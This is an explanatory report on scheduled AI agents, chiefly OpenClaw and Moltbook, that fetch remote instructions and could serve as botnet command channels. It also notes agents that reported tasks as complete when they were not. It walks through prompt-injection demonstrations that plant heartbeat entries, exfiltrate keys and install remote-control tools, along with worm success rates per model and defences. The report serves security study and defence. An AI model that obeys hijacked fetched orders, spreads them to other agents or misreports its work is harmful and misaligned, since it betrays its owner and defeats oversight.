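# AI agents that fetch instructions on a schedule: their use as botnet command channels, and how to contain them

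## Scheduled AI agents, botnets and command channels

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a command line. It chooses a tool, uses it, reads the result and repeats until the task is done. Many owners now leave agents running day and night on a timer. Each time the timer goes off, some of these agents download text from a fixed internet address and follow the instructions in it. Anyone who controls that text can direct every agent that reads it. Criminals have long controlled botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, in much the same way.

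### Agents, harnesses and skills

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when combined with a harness, the software that supplies its prompts, memory, tools, credentials and timers. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes one harness in detail. For the study, several agents ran in a live laboratory for two weeks while twenty researchers tried to break them. In this harness, a gateway program connects a model of the owner's choice to messaging apps, tools, a scheduler and files that serve as long-term memory. The agent's standing instructions are stored in plain text files, which the gateway copies into the model's input on every turn. The agent can edit these files, including those that hold its operating instructions.

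Shapira and colleagues also define three roles around an agent. The owner sets the agent up and can change or withdraw its permissions. The provider is the organisation that supplies the model. Everyone else is a non-owner and has no authority over the agent, whatever name they write under.

Owners extend their agents with skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teach an agent a task. In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared skills to a powerful plugin system and added that their scripts can steal the owner's cryptocurrency.

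The timer, usually called a heartbeat, wakes the agent at intervals to work through a standing checklist. OpenClaw, the assistant at the centre of this subject, has a default interval of 30 minutes for most set-ups, according to its documentation. Other frameworks have the same feature. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, a manual page for the Hermes agent, gives the example of an owner who has the agent check every 15 minutes whether the automated tests on a code change have finished. That agent reads something remote, but its owner typed the order. In a fetch-and-follow loop, the order also comes from the remote text. The loop's instruction source is the file, page, feed or account from which it takes that text.

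### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Prompt injection happens when an agent reads material containing instructions its owner never gave, and the model obeys them. The name comes from SQL injection, an attack in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that the comparison misleads engineers because SQL injection has a fix. With a parameterised query, the database engine can never interpret the visitor's entry as a command.

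A language model has no place for such a barrier. It receives the owner's request and a stranger's web page as one sequence of text, and uses all of it to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word. David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that asks a model to score job applications. If a candidate hides a line in a CV asking the model to approve the application, the model may well do so.

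Developers train models to prioritize their instructions over anything in the data that resembles an instruction. They also mark outside text as data and try to detect attacks. David C expects these measures to make injection less likely but not to prevent it entirely, and would rather engineers treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who has fewer. If developers can't make the model immune, the most damage an injection can do depends on the model's permissions.

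Fetch-and-follow loops have a further weakness that even perfect separation of instructions from data would not fix. The owner has told the agent to treat the remote text as instructions, so a model that separated the two flawlessly would still classify that text as instructions. Only the model's own judgement about a particular order could then stop it from using its tools to carry out that order.

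### OpenClaw and Moltbook

OpenClaw is a free, open-source assistant that runs on its owner's machine and takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025. It was called Clawd or Clawdbot until Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, objected, and then Moltbot for three days in January 2026. When the project announced its current name, it reported more than 100,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub and called prompt injection an "industry-wide unsolved problem". On 28 January 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a forum where such agents post, comment and vote while people watch. Meta agreed to buy it that March, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026), and it is still running.

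To join Moltbook, an owner sent the agent a link to a skill file on the site. Willison found that the file included an entry for the agent's heartbeat checklist. If at least four hours had passed since the last visit, the agent was to download a second file from moltbook.com and follow it. Willison described this as "fetch and follow instructions from the internet every four hours", and hoped the site's owner would never turn on its users or lose control of the site.

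The damage such a turn could do depends on the access that owners grant. Ma (2026), in *Moltbook, a social network where AI agents hang together*, quotes the security company Palo Alto Networks, which found that the assistant needs access to passwords and other credentials, browser history and cookies, and every file on the system to work as designed. That applies to an assistant installed on somebody's everyday computer. Shapira and colleagues instead ran each agent on a separate rented machine, where an owner can grant access one service at a time.

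### The parts of a botnet

A botnet is a set of compromised machines or agents directed by one operator. Its parts are easiest to see in Mirai, which spread through home routers and security cameras in 2016. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (Famera, Hilger and colleagues, 2025) examines Mirai through its source code.

Devices already in the Mirai botnet spread the infection by scanning the internet for others that accepted remote logins and trying common username and password pairs on them. An operator also needs persistence, a way to make the foothold last, so Mirai closed the entry point behind it to keep rival malware from taking over the device. The infected device then contacted a server whose address was built into the program. This connection was its command and control (C2) channel, through which an operator sends orders to compromised machines and gets results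 back. Most orders were to flood a target with traffic, and the results included the address and login of each newly cracked device.

Mirai infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day and more than 600,000 at its peak. In September 2016 its operators used 145,000 of them to attack the hosting company OVH with 1.1 terabits of traffic per second.

Mirai used a central command channel, with every bot reporting to the operator's own server. Famera and colleagues note that a central channel lets the operator watch the whole botnet. It also gives defenders a single target. In a peer-to-peer botnet, the bots pass orders among themselves, so there is no single server to seize, but the operator has a poorer view of the network. Hybrid designs use some bots as servers for the rest and encrypt the traffic between them.

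An operator can also post orders on a public platform, for instance from a social media account, without renting or building any infrastructure. The bots' traffic then goes to a site that millions of people visit for ordinary reasons, so defenders can hardly block it, though the company that runs the site can delete the account. Moltbook combines elements of both designs. Its heartbeat file is a central channel with one publisher, while its forum is a public platform where many parties write text that agents read.

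Orders can reach a bot by pushing or by polling. With pushing, the bot holds a connection open and the operator can send an order through it at any moment. Many older botnets did this over Internet Relay Chat, where all the bots sat in one chat room and a single typed line reached every bot. With polling, the bot calls out at intervals to check for new orders. An order may wait a full interval, which on Moltbook's schedule meant four hours or more, but the operator needs no way into the bot's network. The bot starts each exchange with an outgoing request, which home routers and office firewalls generally let through. Regular outbound contact from a compromised machine to its command channel is called beaconing. A heartbeat that fetches remote text is also polling, even though the machine is not compromised.

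Defenders have three standard remedies. A takedown removes a botnet's command infrastructure, usually through a court order or the cooperation of the companies that host it. A sinkhole is a server that defenders run to receive traffic meant for a command channel. Revocation cancels a key, token, account or package so that whatever depends on it stops working.

### What "AI botnet" can mean

"AI botnet" can refer to three different situations. Here it means a botnet whose bots are AI agents. The agents receive their orders as ordinary sentences, and the language model carries them out with tools the owner installed. A virus scanner may find nothing on the machine, because the botnet doesn't need a malicious program there.

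A criminal can also use a language model to write malware or manage servers for a botnet of ordinary infected computers. The model may speed up the criminal's work, but the bots run conventional code and defenders look for them with the usual methods.

Some malware uses an AI company's service as a relay. The infected machine fetches its commands from an account on that service, as it might from a webmail account, and the model behind the service doesn't have to interpret anything. For the AI company, this is a problem of abusive accounts that doesn't involve its other customers' agents.

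*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) reviews 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. Brodt and colleagues use the word promptware for prompt injection elaborate enough to behave like malware, for example by persisting or taking new orders. Two of their cases, both from October 2024, are easy to confuse because their nicknames are nearly the same. In ZombAI, text planted in ChatGPT's memory made the chatbot return repeatedly to a GitHub discussion page for new instructions. Brodt and colleagues count it as the first command channel native to promptware. In ZombAIs, a web page led an agent built on Claude to run ordinary malware, which then connected to its own server.

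Brodt and colleagues rightly say that the Claude demonstration had no promptware command channel. The agent was used to get into the machine, which then joined a conventional botnet and would have stayed in it even if the owner had deleted the agent. By their count, only two of the 36 cases had a command channel that ran through the model itself, so such channels were still rare in January 2026, even among demonstrations.

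### A latent command channel

All those cases begin with an attacker getting malicious text in front of a model, but in a fetch-and-follow loop the owner sets up the channel deliberately, for an innocent reason. *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw*, an analysis by the AI security company Irregular, therefore likens Moltbook at scale to an "opt-in botnet". It also describes the site's feed as an "unauthenticated control plane", meaning the part of a system that carries orders rather than content. The setup closely resembles Mirai.

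| Part | Mirai in 2016 | An agent with the Moltbook skill, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Guessed passwords | The owner sends the agent a link to the skill |
| Persistence | Malware that shuts the door behind it | An entry in the agent's heartbeat checklist |
| Command channel | A server at an address fixed in the code | A file at an address fixed in the checklist |
| Orders | Attack commands | Instructions in plain language |
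| Results | Addresses and logins of new victims | Posts, comments and votes |

A loop is a latent command channel if agents with real permissions return to one source on a schedule and carry out what they find there. The term does not imply that the people who run the source, such as Moltbook's operator, are malicious, or that anyone has compromised the source or the agents. For the channel to become active, someone who means harm must gain the power to change the text, but nothing on the owners' machines has to change. A fleet is all the agents that take instructions from the same source or share the same framework. Irregular lists what a repurposed fleet could do: knock services offline, manipulate discussion across platforms, consume computing power that others pay for, and relay traffic for people who want to hide its origin.

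The description also fits much respectable software, which is a fair objection to it. Browsers and phones contact one company's servers on a schedule and install what they find, and few people call them latent botnets. Irregular classes the risk from Moltbook's maintainers as a supply-chain attack, the usual category for a poisoned update. But a well-built updater checks a cryptographic signature before it installs anything, so an intruder who takes over the download server still cannot issue a working update without the vendor's signing key. The Moltbook entry that Willison quoted had the agent fetch a file and follow it, with no such check.

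Agents are also less reliable bots than cameras. Mirai's devices ran any command they received, whereas a model may refuse or misread one, and in Shapira and colleagues' laboratory, scheduled tasks often failed to run. The danger of a latent channel therefore depends on how easily an attacker could take over an instruction source, what share of the agents would follow the commands, and whether defenders could detect and cut the channel before the next heartbeat.

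## How a fetch-and-follow loop works and who can give it orders

### One cycle in OpenClaw

OpenClaw's timer runs in the gateway, the program that connects the model to its tools and chat apps. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* manual page, the timer fires every 30 minutes by default, or every hour if the agent reaches Anthropic's models through an account login. Other events, such as the end of a background task, can wake the agent early.

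Before each heartbeat, the gateway checks whether any rule blocks it. It skips heartbeats outside the active hours an owner has set and postpones them while a scheduled job is running. It also skips them if the checklist, a file called HEARTBEAT.md, contains only blank lines and headings, which avoids a pointless model call. Joining Moltbook therefore turns heartbeats on for an owner whose checklist was empty.

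If the run goes ahead, the gateway sends the model a fixed prompt in the place where the owner's messages normally go. The prompt includes an instruction to read HEARTBEAT.md and "Follow it strictly", and its wording is the same whoever wrote the checklist. By default the run uses the agent's main session, so the model also receives the recent conversation with the owner. Owners can choose a fresh session for each heartbeat, which the manual presents mainly as a way to cut costs.

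The agent then works down the list. For the Moltbook entry, it checks its memory for the time of the last visit and, if enough time has passed, downloads heartbeat.md from moltbook.com. Only this text comes from outside, but the prompt directs the model to the checklist, and the checklist entry directs it to fetch the text and follow it. The agent carries out the instructions in the text with the same tools it uses for its owner's errands. The gateway stops the run after ten minutes unless the owner has set another limit.

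If nothing needs the owner's attention, the model ends by returning a short fixed acknowledgement, which the gateway discards along with up to 300 characters of other text. Anything longer counts as an alert. As of July 2026, the default destination for heartbeat messages is "none", so even an alert reaches no chat app until the owner picks one. The web chat history also hides heartbeat prompts and bare acknowledgements.

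The session transcript can still contain all of this, which helps an investigator afterwards. But an owner who waits for the agent to report a problem could miss a hijacked run. The agent's reply is also poor evidence of what happened. Shapira and colleagues recorded several cases in which an agent reported a task as complete when the state of the machine showed otherwise.

### Cron jobs and other frameworks

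OpenClaw also has a scheduler for cron jobs, which run at set times and are named after the Unix scheduler. A cron job can run in its own session, use a different model and send its result to a particular channel. OpenClaw now calls this feature Automations and recommends it for precise timing. It recommends heartbeats for work that benefits from the full conversation and doesn't need exact timing.

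In practice people combine heartbeats and cron jobs. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) put thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, and used cron jobs to prompt each one to check its heartbeat list. Each agent ran about 400 sessions, or one every 25 minutes. Turning off the heartbeat would probably not have stopped those agents, because cron was waking them. Anyone who wants to shut down a loop has to check both the heartbeat and the cron jobs.

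Nanobot, a small open-source agent, works almost identically to OpenClaw. Its heartbeat also fires every 30 minutes by default, with a fixed prompt to carry out each task in a HEARTBEAT.md file. If there is nothing to do, the agent returns the same kind of acknowledgement. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Nanobot in *After the Attacker Leaves* to study instructions that outlast the session in which an attacker planted them.

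Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, shows its user more of what it is doing. Users can schedule work in the cloud, in the desktop app, or with a command that repeats a prompt for as long as a session stays open. If the user names an interval, Claude converts it to a cron schedule and confirms the timing. Claude can also choose a new delay after each round, in which case it prints the delay and the reason for it. In an example from Anthropic, Claude watches the tests and review comments on a code change and waits longer between rounds once activity dies down. The user normally supplies the prompt, so this becomes a fetch-and-follow loop only if the prompt tells Claude to take orders from somewhere else.

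### How often Moltbook's agents check in

Moltbook's recommended interval between checks has become much shorter. The checklist entry that Willison copied on 30 January 2026 set a minimum of four hours, and Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook* still gave four hours in February. By the time of Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, the skill file recommended a check every 30 minutes. Zenity Labs saw posts that had held leading positions for more than 17 days, so its visit was in mid-February at the earliest.

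An agent that joined in January presumably kept its four-hour entry unless something rewrote it, so agents on both schedules may now be polling the same file. The heartbeat file suggests checking direct messages on every visit but the feed only every few hours, though Zenity Labs infers from the file's list of commands that agents fetch the feed on every cycle. If agents follow the suggested schedule, the site's operator can reach them every half hour, while people who write posts have to wait longer.

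### Who can change the orders

The site's operator can change the heartbeat file at any time, as Willison warned. Agents would pick up the change because their checklist entry points to the file's web address, so they follow whatever the site serves at that moment. The installation steps he quoted also have the agent save a copy of heartbeat.md on its own machine. If the entry pointed to that copy instead, a later change on the website would have no effect until somebody reinstalled the skill. ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw skills, similarly warns on a Moltbook skill that an operator "could modify hosted docs to change agent behavior".

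A sale can also transfer control to a new operator. When Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, it gained the power to write the file, and no agent owner had to approve the change. Many owners would trust Meta's security staff more than a founder who boasted that he hadn't written a line of the site's code, but a buyer with worse intentions would have gained the same power.

An intruder can get some of this power without buying anything, and could easily have done so three days after Moltbook opened. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, describes a hole its researchers found within minutes of browsing the site. Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a database service designed for websites to include an access key in the code they send to browsers. The key is harmless if the site has set rules on what each visitor may read and change. Moltbook had set none, so anyone who copied the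 key could read and write the entire database. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same hole independently.

The database held login tokens for 1.5 million registered agents and records of about 17,000 human owners, an average of about 88 agents per owner. Nothing stopped a person from registering agents in bulk, so the number of registrations doesn't show how many agents were working. The database also held 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained working keys for OpenAI's services. A Moltbook token gave no access to the owner's computer, but it let its holder post and send messages as that agent. Moltbook requires human approval before a private conversation can begin, and Tenable pointed out that someone with a leaked token could get around this safeguard by impersonating an agent.

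Wiz also showed that outsiders could write to the site by changing the text of an existing post. Moltbook's first repair, at 23:29 UTC on 31 January, closed off the tables containing tokens and email addresses, but anyone could still edit any post until 00:44 the next morning. Wiz reported no change to heartbeat.md. Shemesh, writing on a personal site, describes the skill files as plain documents on a content delivery network, which would put them outside the database. The flaw therefore let outsiders change what agents read on the forum, but probably not the file that every agent fetches.

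Someone can also take over an instruction source that its publisher has abandoned. If a company closes and lets its domain name lapse, anyone can register it, and agents whose checklists still include the address will fetch the new owner's text. An encrypted connection doesn't prevent this, because the new owner can obtain a valid certificate for the domain.

Brodt and colleagues mention a related attack from July 2025, called ForcedLeak, in which researchers targeted Agentforce, Salesforce's service for business agents. Agentforce had an expired domain on its list of approved addresses. An attacker could buy such a domain for $5 and have customer records sent there. The hostile instructions came in through a web form, and the domain only received the stolen data. If the expired domain belonged to an instruction source, its buyer could also write the orders.

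Other Moltbook users can also put text in front of the agents. Moltbook's heartbeat file includes commands that return the 15 newest posts, both from the agent's own feed and from the whole site. Wiz found that a person could publish as an "agent" with a simple web request, and that Moltbook had no way to tell people from agents.

A post is a weaker channel than the heartbeat file. The owner's checklist includes an instruction to follow the file, whereas the agent only reads posts along the way. Posts also drop out of view quickly. Zenity Labs found that spam pushed an ordinary post out of the newest 15 in less than a minute, though elsewhere it estimated that posts stay visible for five to ten minutes. If agents check every 30 minutes at random times, about 3% of them will check while a one-minute post is visible and a third while a ten-minute post is, but all of them can fetch the heartbeat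 file.

The last way to give the agent orders is through files on its own machine. HEARTBEAT.md is an ordinary file, so the owner, the agent or any program with access to the folder can add a line to it. The agent might add one while acting on hostile text it has just read. Terra Security's *We Asked OpenClaw How to Hack It. It Gave Us the Blueprint* explains that OpenClaw labels text from web pages and emails as untrusted but does not label files in the agent's workspace this way. A skill's publisher can also change the skill's text after an owner has installed it. If HEARTBEAT.md refers to that text, the agent may read the new version as a trusted local file.

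OpenClaw didn't accept Terra Security's finding as a vulnerability. It said that an owner who points the checklist at somebody else's routine has chosen to trust that person. That is a fair description, but the owner chose after seeing one version of the routine, and the publisher can replace it without asking the owner again.

Shared documents cause the same problem. One agent in Shapira and colleagues' laboratory kept a link in its memory to rules on a public page. A non-owner who could edit the page changed the agent's behaviour by adding rules. The agent acted on them after a person reminded it to check the page, so the experiment did not involve an unattended loop, but it shows that a person can gain lasting influence over an agent without touching its machine again.

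### An updater with no signature

A signature check protects ordinary software updates, so someone who bought a publisher's lapsed domain could halt the updates but not issue new ones. The Moltbook entry has no such check, so the web address is the only proof of who wrote the text. Publishers could sign instruction files too, but a signature would not protect against a publisher who turned hostile.

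Version numbers let an updater refuse an older release and let an administrator find out which machines run which code. The Moltbook entry has the agent fetch the current text without a version number or digital fingerprint to check it against. If someone altered the file and restored it an hour later, the checklist would not show whether the agent had followed the altered version. The owner would have to look for the altered text in the session transcript, which might no longer contain it.

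Shemesh gives the version number of Moltbook's skill as 1.7.0 and adds that the heartbeat file includes an instruction to check for skill updates. This instruction helps an honest operator distribute changes. But because it is in the fetched file, anyone who can rewrite that file can remove it or send the agents to a different update.

### How close an ordinary loop comes to command and control

Brodt and colleagues set two conditions for command and control through promptware. The attacker's foothold must persist beyond a single session, and the application must fetch untrusted internet data that carries the attacker's instructions.

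They describe two ways hostile text can persist. It can sit in an email or document, though the attacker can't be sure the application will ever retrieve it. It can also be stored in the application's long-term memory, which the model receives in every session. A heartbeat entry is closer to memory, because the agent reads the checklist each time the timer wakes it.

Even without an attacker, an ordinary fetch-and-follow loop has the mechanisms for both conditions, because the owner has installed a lasting entry and the agent fetches remote text on a schedule. But the loop is not yet a command channel by the paper's definitions. The paper defines persistence as the survival of malicious instructions, and the owner added this entry for an innocent purpose.

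Whether the loop fetches untrusted data depends on the source. Moltbook's feed was untrusted from the first day because strangers write it. The heartbeat file is as trustworthy as whoever controls it at the time.

A ready-made loop saves an attacker a lot of work. Brodt and colleagues divide an attack into seven stages and place command and control fifth, after the attacker has got text into the model's input, overcome its refusals, explored the surroundings and secured a foothold. Someone who takes over the source a loop fetches from gets both a way into the model's input and a foothold at once.

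The model may still refuse a harmful order, but Brodt and colleagues note that an attacker does not need to overcome refusals if the order is for something the model would do anyway. Agents following Moltbook's file routinely read messages, post and vote, so an order to promote a particular post would be hard to distinguish from their usual activity. A model would more easily recognise the harm in an order to send the owner's passwords to a stranger.

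### How fast a changed order spreads

Suppose every agent checks a source at the same interval, T, and their timers started at random moments. At time t after someone changes the text, a fraction t/T of the agents have fetched the new version, and by time T all of them have. On average, an agent fetches it after T/2.

The table applies this to the three intervals in OpenClaw and Moltbook. Its last column assumes that an agent has a 10% chance of obeying the order at each check and that the checks are independent, so the chance that it obeys at least once in n checks is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

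| Interval | Agents reached in 15 minutes | Agents reached in one hour | Checks in 24 hours | Chance of obeying at least once in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 50% | 100% | 48 | 99% |
| 1 hour | 25% | 100% | 24 | 92% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 25% | 6 | 47% |

If defenders take an hour to restore the file, the whole fleet will already have fetched the new text at a 30-minute interval, and a quarter of it will have done so at a four-hour interval. To restore the file before a tenth of the agents have fetched the new text, defenders have three minutes at the 30-minute interval and 24 minutes at the four-hour interval.

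Moltbook's record suggests that would be hard. After Wiz first reported the database problem, Moltbook took two hours and 38 minutes to block outsiders from editing posts, with Wiz helping throughout. A hostile heartbeat file left up that long would have reached about two-thirds of a fleet on the four-hour schedule then in force.

An agent that fetches a malicious instruction may not obey it. If each agent has a 10% chance of obeying at each check, about 19% of the faster fleet would obey within the first hour, because every agent would check twice, compared with 2.5% of the slower fleet. A longer interval therefore gives defenders more time, but it also delays legitimate updates.

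The assumption of random timers is only roughly right. Cron schedules follow the clock, so owners who ask for a check every 30 minutes may all get one on the hour and the half hour. A change made at 10:01 would then reach all their agents at once, 29 minutes later. Anthropic's manual has rules for jitter, small offsets that spread scheduled runs out, but they do not apply when Claude chooses its own delays. Active hours, sleeping computers and failed timers all slow the spread of a change.

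Independence between checks is much more doubtful. An agent that receives the same text twice, with the same model and similar surroundings, will tend to respond the same way. Xu and colleagues measured something close to this on Nanobot. Once a hostile task was in the checklist, they woke a fresh agent five times and counted how often it carried out the task. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent had accepted three of 30 planted tasks, and it carried out all three in every round. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it had accepted 18, and it carried out 17 of them in the first round and 15 in the fifth.

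If each agent responded the same way at every check, a 10% chance of obeying would mean that one agent in ten obeys at its first check and the rest never do. After 24 hours, 10% of agents would have obeyed at either interval, compared with 99% and 47% if the checks were independent. A shorter interval would only bring those agents under control sooner.

Real fleets probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Xu and colleagues set their models to choose the most likely next token every time, which makes repetition more likely than under the more random settings many agents use. Their agents also started each round with no conversation history, whereas OpenClaw's heartbeat normally runs in the main session, where any earlier refusal or compliance stays in the model's input. The operator can also raise the total by changing the instruction between checks until more agents comply.

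## Experiments in taking over the loop

The 10% chance of obeying used above was only an assumption. Since 2024, researchers have hijacked their own agents and, more recently, measured how often the hijacking worked. In most of these experiments, the attacker first has to get a hostile loop installed through text that the agent reads, a step that an attacker who took over Moltbook's heartbeat file could skip.

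### From ChatGPT to Agent Commander

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, began with ChatGPT, which by 2024 had a memory that persisted between conversations. In his post *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, he recounts telling OpenAI in May 2024 that a prompt injection could plant false memories. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. Rehberger then showed that a planted memory could keep leaking the user's data, and OpenAI mitigated the flaw.

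In October 2024, ZombAI used a memory planted in ChatGPT as a command channel. Embrace The Red's *AI Domination* describes hijacked ChatGPT instances joining a central system that could update their instructions. ChatGPT had no heartbeat to run it on a schedule then, so an instance could fetch new instructions only while its user was chatting with it.

OpenClaw's heartbeat supplied the missing timer. *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* (McCauley, Schulz and colleagues, 2026), published for the security company HiddenLayer on 3 February, demonstrates an attack that used it. A user asked the agent to summarise a web page, and text hidden in the page led the model to run a script. The script added an entry to the agent's heartbeat checklist, which made the agent check the researchers' server for new tasks every 30 minutes and carry them out. One task had it send off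 the owner's API keys and tokens, which OpenClaw stored as plain text. OpenClaw never asked the user for approval. The paper doesn't name the model.

Running the script was the model's only bad decision before the loop was in place. An attacker who can run a script already controls much of the machine and could install ordinary malware. This attacker chose the heartbeat entry instead, which provided a channel with no malicious program for a virus scanner to find.

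Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?*, also from February 2026, describes an attack on an office worker whose agent can read company documents. While handling a document that contains hidden instructions, the agent connects itself to a Telegram account the attacker controls. The attacker can then send the agent orders directly, without waiting for a timer. In the demonstration, the agent found files on the user's computer, sent out their contents and deleted them.

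Zenity Labs then added a polling channel. On the attacker's orders, the agent created a Windows scheduled task that rewrote its identity file every two minutes, so that the agent kept fetching instructions from an outside address. If the owner had removed the Telegram connection, the agent would still have been hijacked, because the task ran in Windows, outside OpenClaw. Finally, the agent installed Sliver, a conventional remote-control program. Zenity Labs gives GPT-5.2 as its example model and argues that using another would make no material difference, but it reports no results for other models.

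In March 2026 Rehberger controlled several kinds of agent from one server. Embrace The Red's *Agent Commander* describes attacks on OpenClaw, Kimi Claw and NanoClaw. The attack on OpenClaw began with a malicious email and needed no human action. Kimi Claw was attacked when its user asked it to analyse a document, and NanoClaw when it visited a website. Rehberger used OpenClaw's heartbeat checklist as a foothold. NanoClaw has no heartbeat, so the injected text created a scheduled task instead.

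All three agents checked in to the same server, where Rehberger typed orders in ordinary English. One agent opened an Outlook inbox, took a screenshot and uploaded it. Rehberger described the result and the agent worked out the steps, whereas conventional bots would have needed a program or at least a list of commands. Rehberger has not released the server software.

Some models were harder to hijack than others. Claude Opus 4.6 caught the most attacks, but after some testing Rehberger found reliable ways past it. NanoClaw was very easy to hijack because its default set-up named no model, so it fell back on one that Rehberger believed was Claude Sonnet 3.5, released in 2024.

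*ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American non-profit MITRE maintains, has included AI agents as a command-and-control technique since 30 January 2026. MITRE (2026) then adopted HiddenLayer's demonstration as a case study. In the July 2026 edition, MITRE still rated the technique "Demonstrated", but it gave malware that relays its commands through an AI company's service the higher rating "Realized", for techniques seen in real attacks.

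### AgentWorm

The demonstrations prove that a takeover is possible, but none includes a count of failed attempts. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran 2,250 trials of a worm, malware that copies itself from one victim to the next. They set up several copies of unmodified OpenClaw on one computer, connected only by a simulated chat channel. They infected one agent by hand and recorded whether it could infect another without further help.

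A trial counted as a success only if the victim met three conditions. Its configuration had to contain the hostile instructions after the conversation. It had to carry out the payload after a restart, which the researchers confirmed from files left on the machine. When it received a harmless request in a new channel, its reply had to pass the instructions on. The infected agent had up to three attempts of eight turns each to persuade the victim.

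The infected agent spread the instructions by sharing a link to a web page, recommending a malicious skill, or pasting them into the chat. One of the three payloads collected information about the machine, another wasted its computing power, and the third had the agent fetch instructions from a web address and carry them out. The third is a fetch-and-follow loop, except that it runs at the start of each session instead of on a timer. Zhang and colleagues tested every combination 50 times on each of five models. The table gives the share of successful trials. Its last column is an average calculated from their results for the fetch-and-follow payload alone.

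| Model | Web page | Skill | Pasted text | All trials | Fetch-and-follow payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% | 69% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% | 47% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% | 51% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% | 26% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% | 57% |

Skills were the most effective route overall, probably because agents normally get instructions from them. But the 82% figure may be too high for a real marketplace. Zhang and colleagues list pre-installed skill packages among the scripted parts of their test, so the figure may leave out the step of persuading an agent to install a stranger's skill.

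The payload seems to have affected success for the more cautious models, although the paper concludes that it made no difference. When the infected agent pasted the instructions into the chat, GLM-5 accepted and spread the information-gathering payload in 62% of trials but the fetch-and-follow payload in only 16%. Some models evidently treat an instruction to fetch further instructions from an unknown address as a warning sign, though Minimax-M2.5 did not.

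The repeated attempts help show whether an agent that refuses once will keep refusing, which the calculation of how fast orders spread left open. Attacks on GLM-5 succeeded on the first attempt in 48% of trials. If each attempt were independent, 86% would have succeeded within three attempts, but only 56% did. For Kimi-K2.5, the success rate rose from 22% to 40%, closer to the 53% expected from independent attempts. Part of the shortfall arises because these figures pool easy and hard combinations of route and payload. Even so, both models fall between an agent that decides afresh each time and one that always repeats its first answer.

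### Restarts, hops and a second framework

In a further 90 trials, Zhang and colleagues restarted each infected agent five times. The hostile instructions were still in the configuration at the fifth restart in every trial. The agents carried out the payload at 90% of restarts if the infection came through a skill, 82% if it came from a web page and 78% if it came as pasted text.

In another 90 trials, the researchers let the worm travel through chains of up to five agents. It averaged 4.8 hops when spread by skills and 4.1 when spread by web pages, since both methods gave every agent in the chain an identical file. It averaged only 3.0 when spread by pasted text, which each agent had to rewrite for the next. A conventional worm copies itself exactly, but here the wording drifted. An order that had claimed a coordinator's authority became a suggestion from a colleague, and the technical directions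 became vaguer.

Zhang and colleagues also project an epidemic among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. Even if owners cleaned half the infected agents in every cycle, between 37% and 58% would remain infected, depending on the model. But they assume that each agent meets five others per cycle and infects them at the laboratory rate. They acknowledge that real channels are full of other messages and that people may notice a strange request to change an agent's configuration. Both would slow the worm, so the projection is better read as an upper bound.

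The worm needed changes before it would run on Hermes, the agent from Nous Research. Hermes scans skills before installing them, and its scanner blocked all the original payloads. Hermes also reads a skill's full text only when a task calls for it, so hostile instructions don't run automatically at startup. Zhang and colleagues adapted the attack and succeeded in 34 of 60 trials (57%) with Minimax-M2.5, the worst model tested. Hermes's design reduced the success rate, which was 91% for attacks through skills on OpenClaw with the same model.

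### Defences against the worm, and who uses them

Zhang and colleagues first tried written rules, which owners can add to an agent's instructions without changing any software. They copied three sets of rules from the OpenClaw community and tested each in 60 trials across four models. Without rules, the worm had succeeded in 65% of trials on those models. General advice to be careful reduced this to 55%. Adding a rule to treat outside text as data reduced it to 53%, one trial fewer. The strictest set, which forbade the agent to change its own configuration at a stranger's request, reduced it to 37%. In many of the trials where the rules failed, the agent had read both the rule and the hostile instructions in the same file, and followed the hostile instructions because they were more specific.

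Limiting which commands an agent could run stopped every payload but did not stop the worm from spreading. Agents still wrote the hostile instructions into their configuration in 75% of trials and passed them on in 70%, about as often as without the limits. An agent could therefore infect others without its owner seeing any harmful commands. A fetch-and-follow payload might also get around the limits through the agent's ordinary browsing tool, because reading a web page does not require a command line.

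OpenClaw's sandbox stopped the worm in every trial. It runs the agent's tools in a container, a sealed-off environment whose files disappear when the session ends, so the hostile text never reached the real configuration. This is strong evidence that the sandbox works against this worm, which depends on changing a file. But the sandbox might not protect an agent whose owner had already put a remote source on its checklist, because an attacker who took over that source wouldn't need to change a file. Embrace The Red warns that attacks on sandboxed agents often still work, because messages pass between the sandbox and agents outside it.

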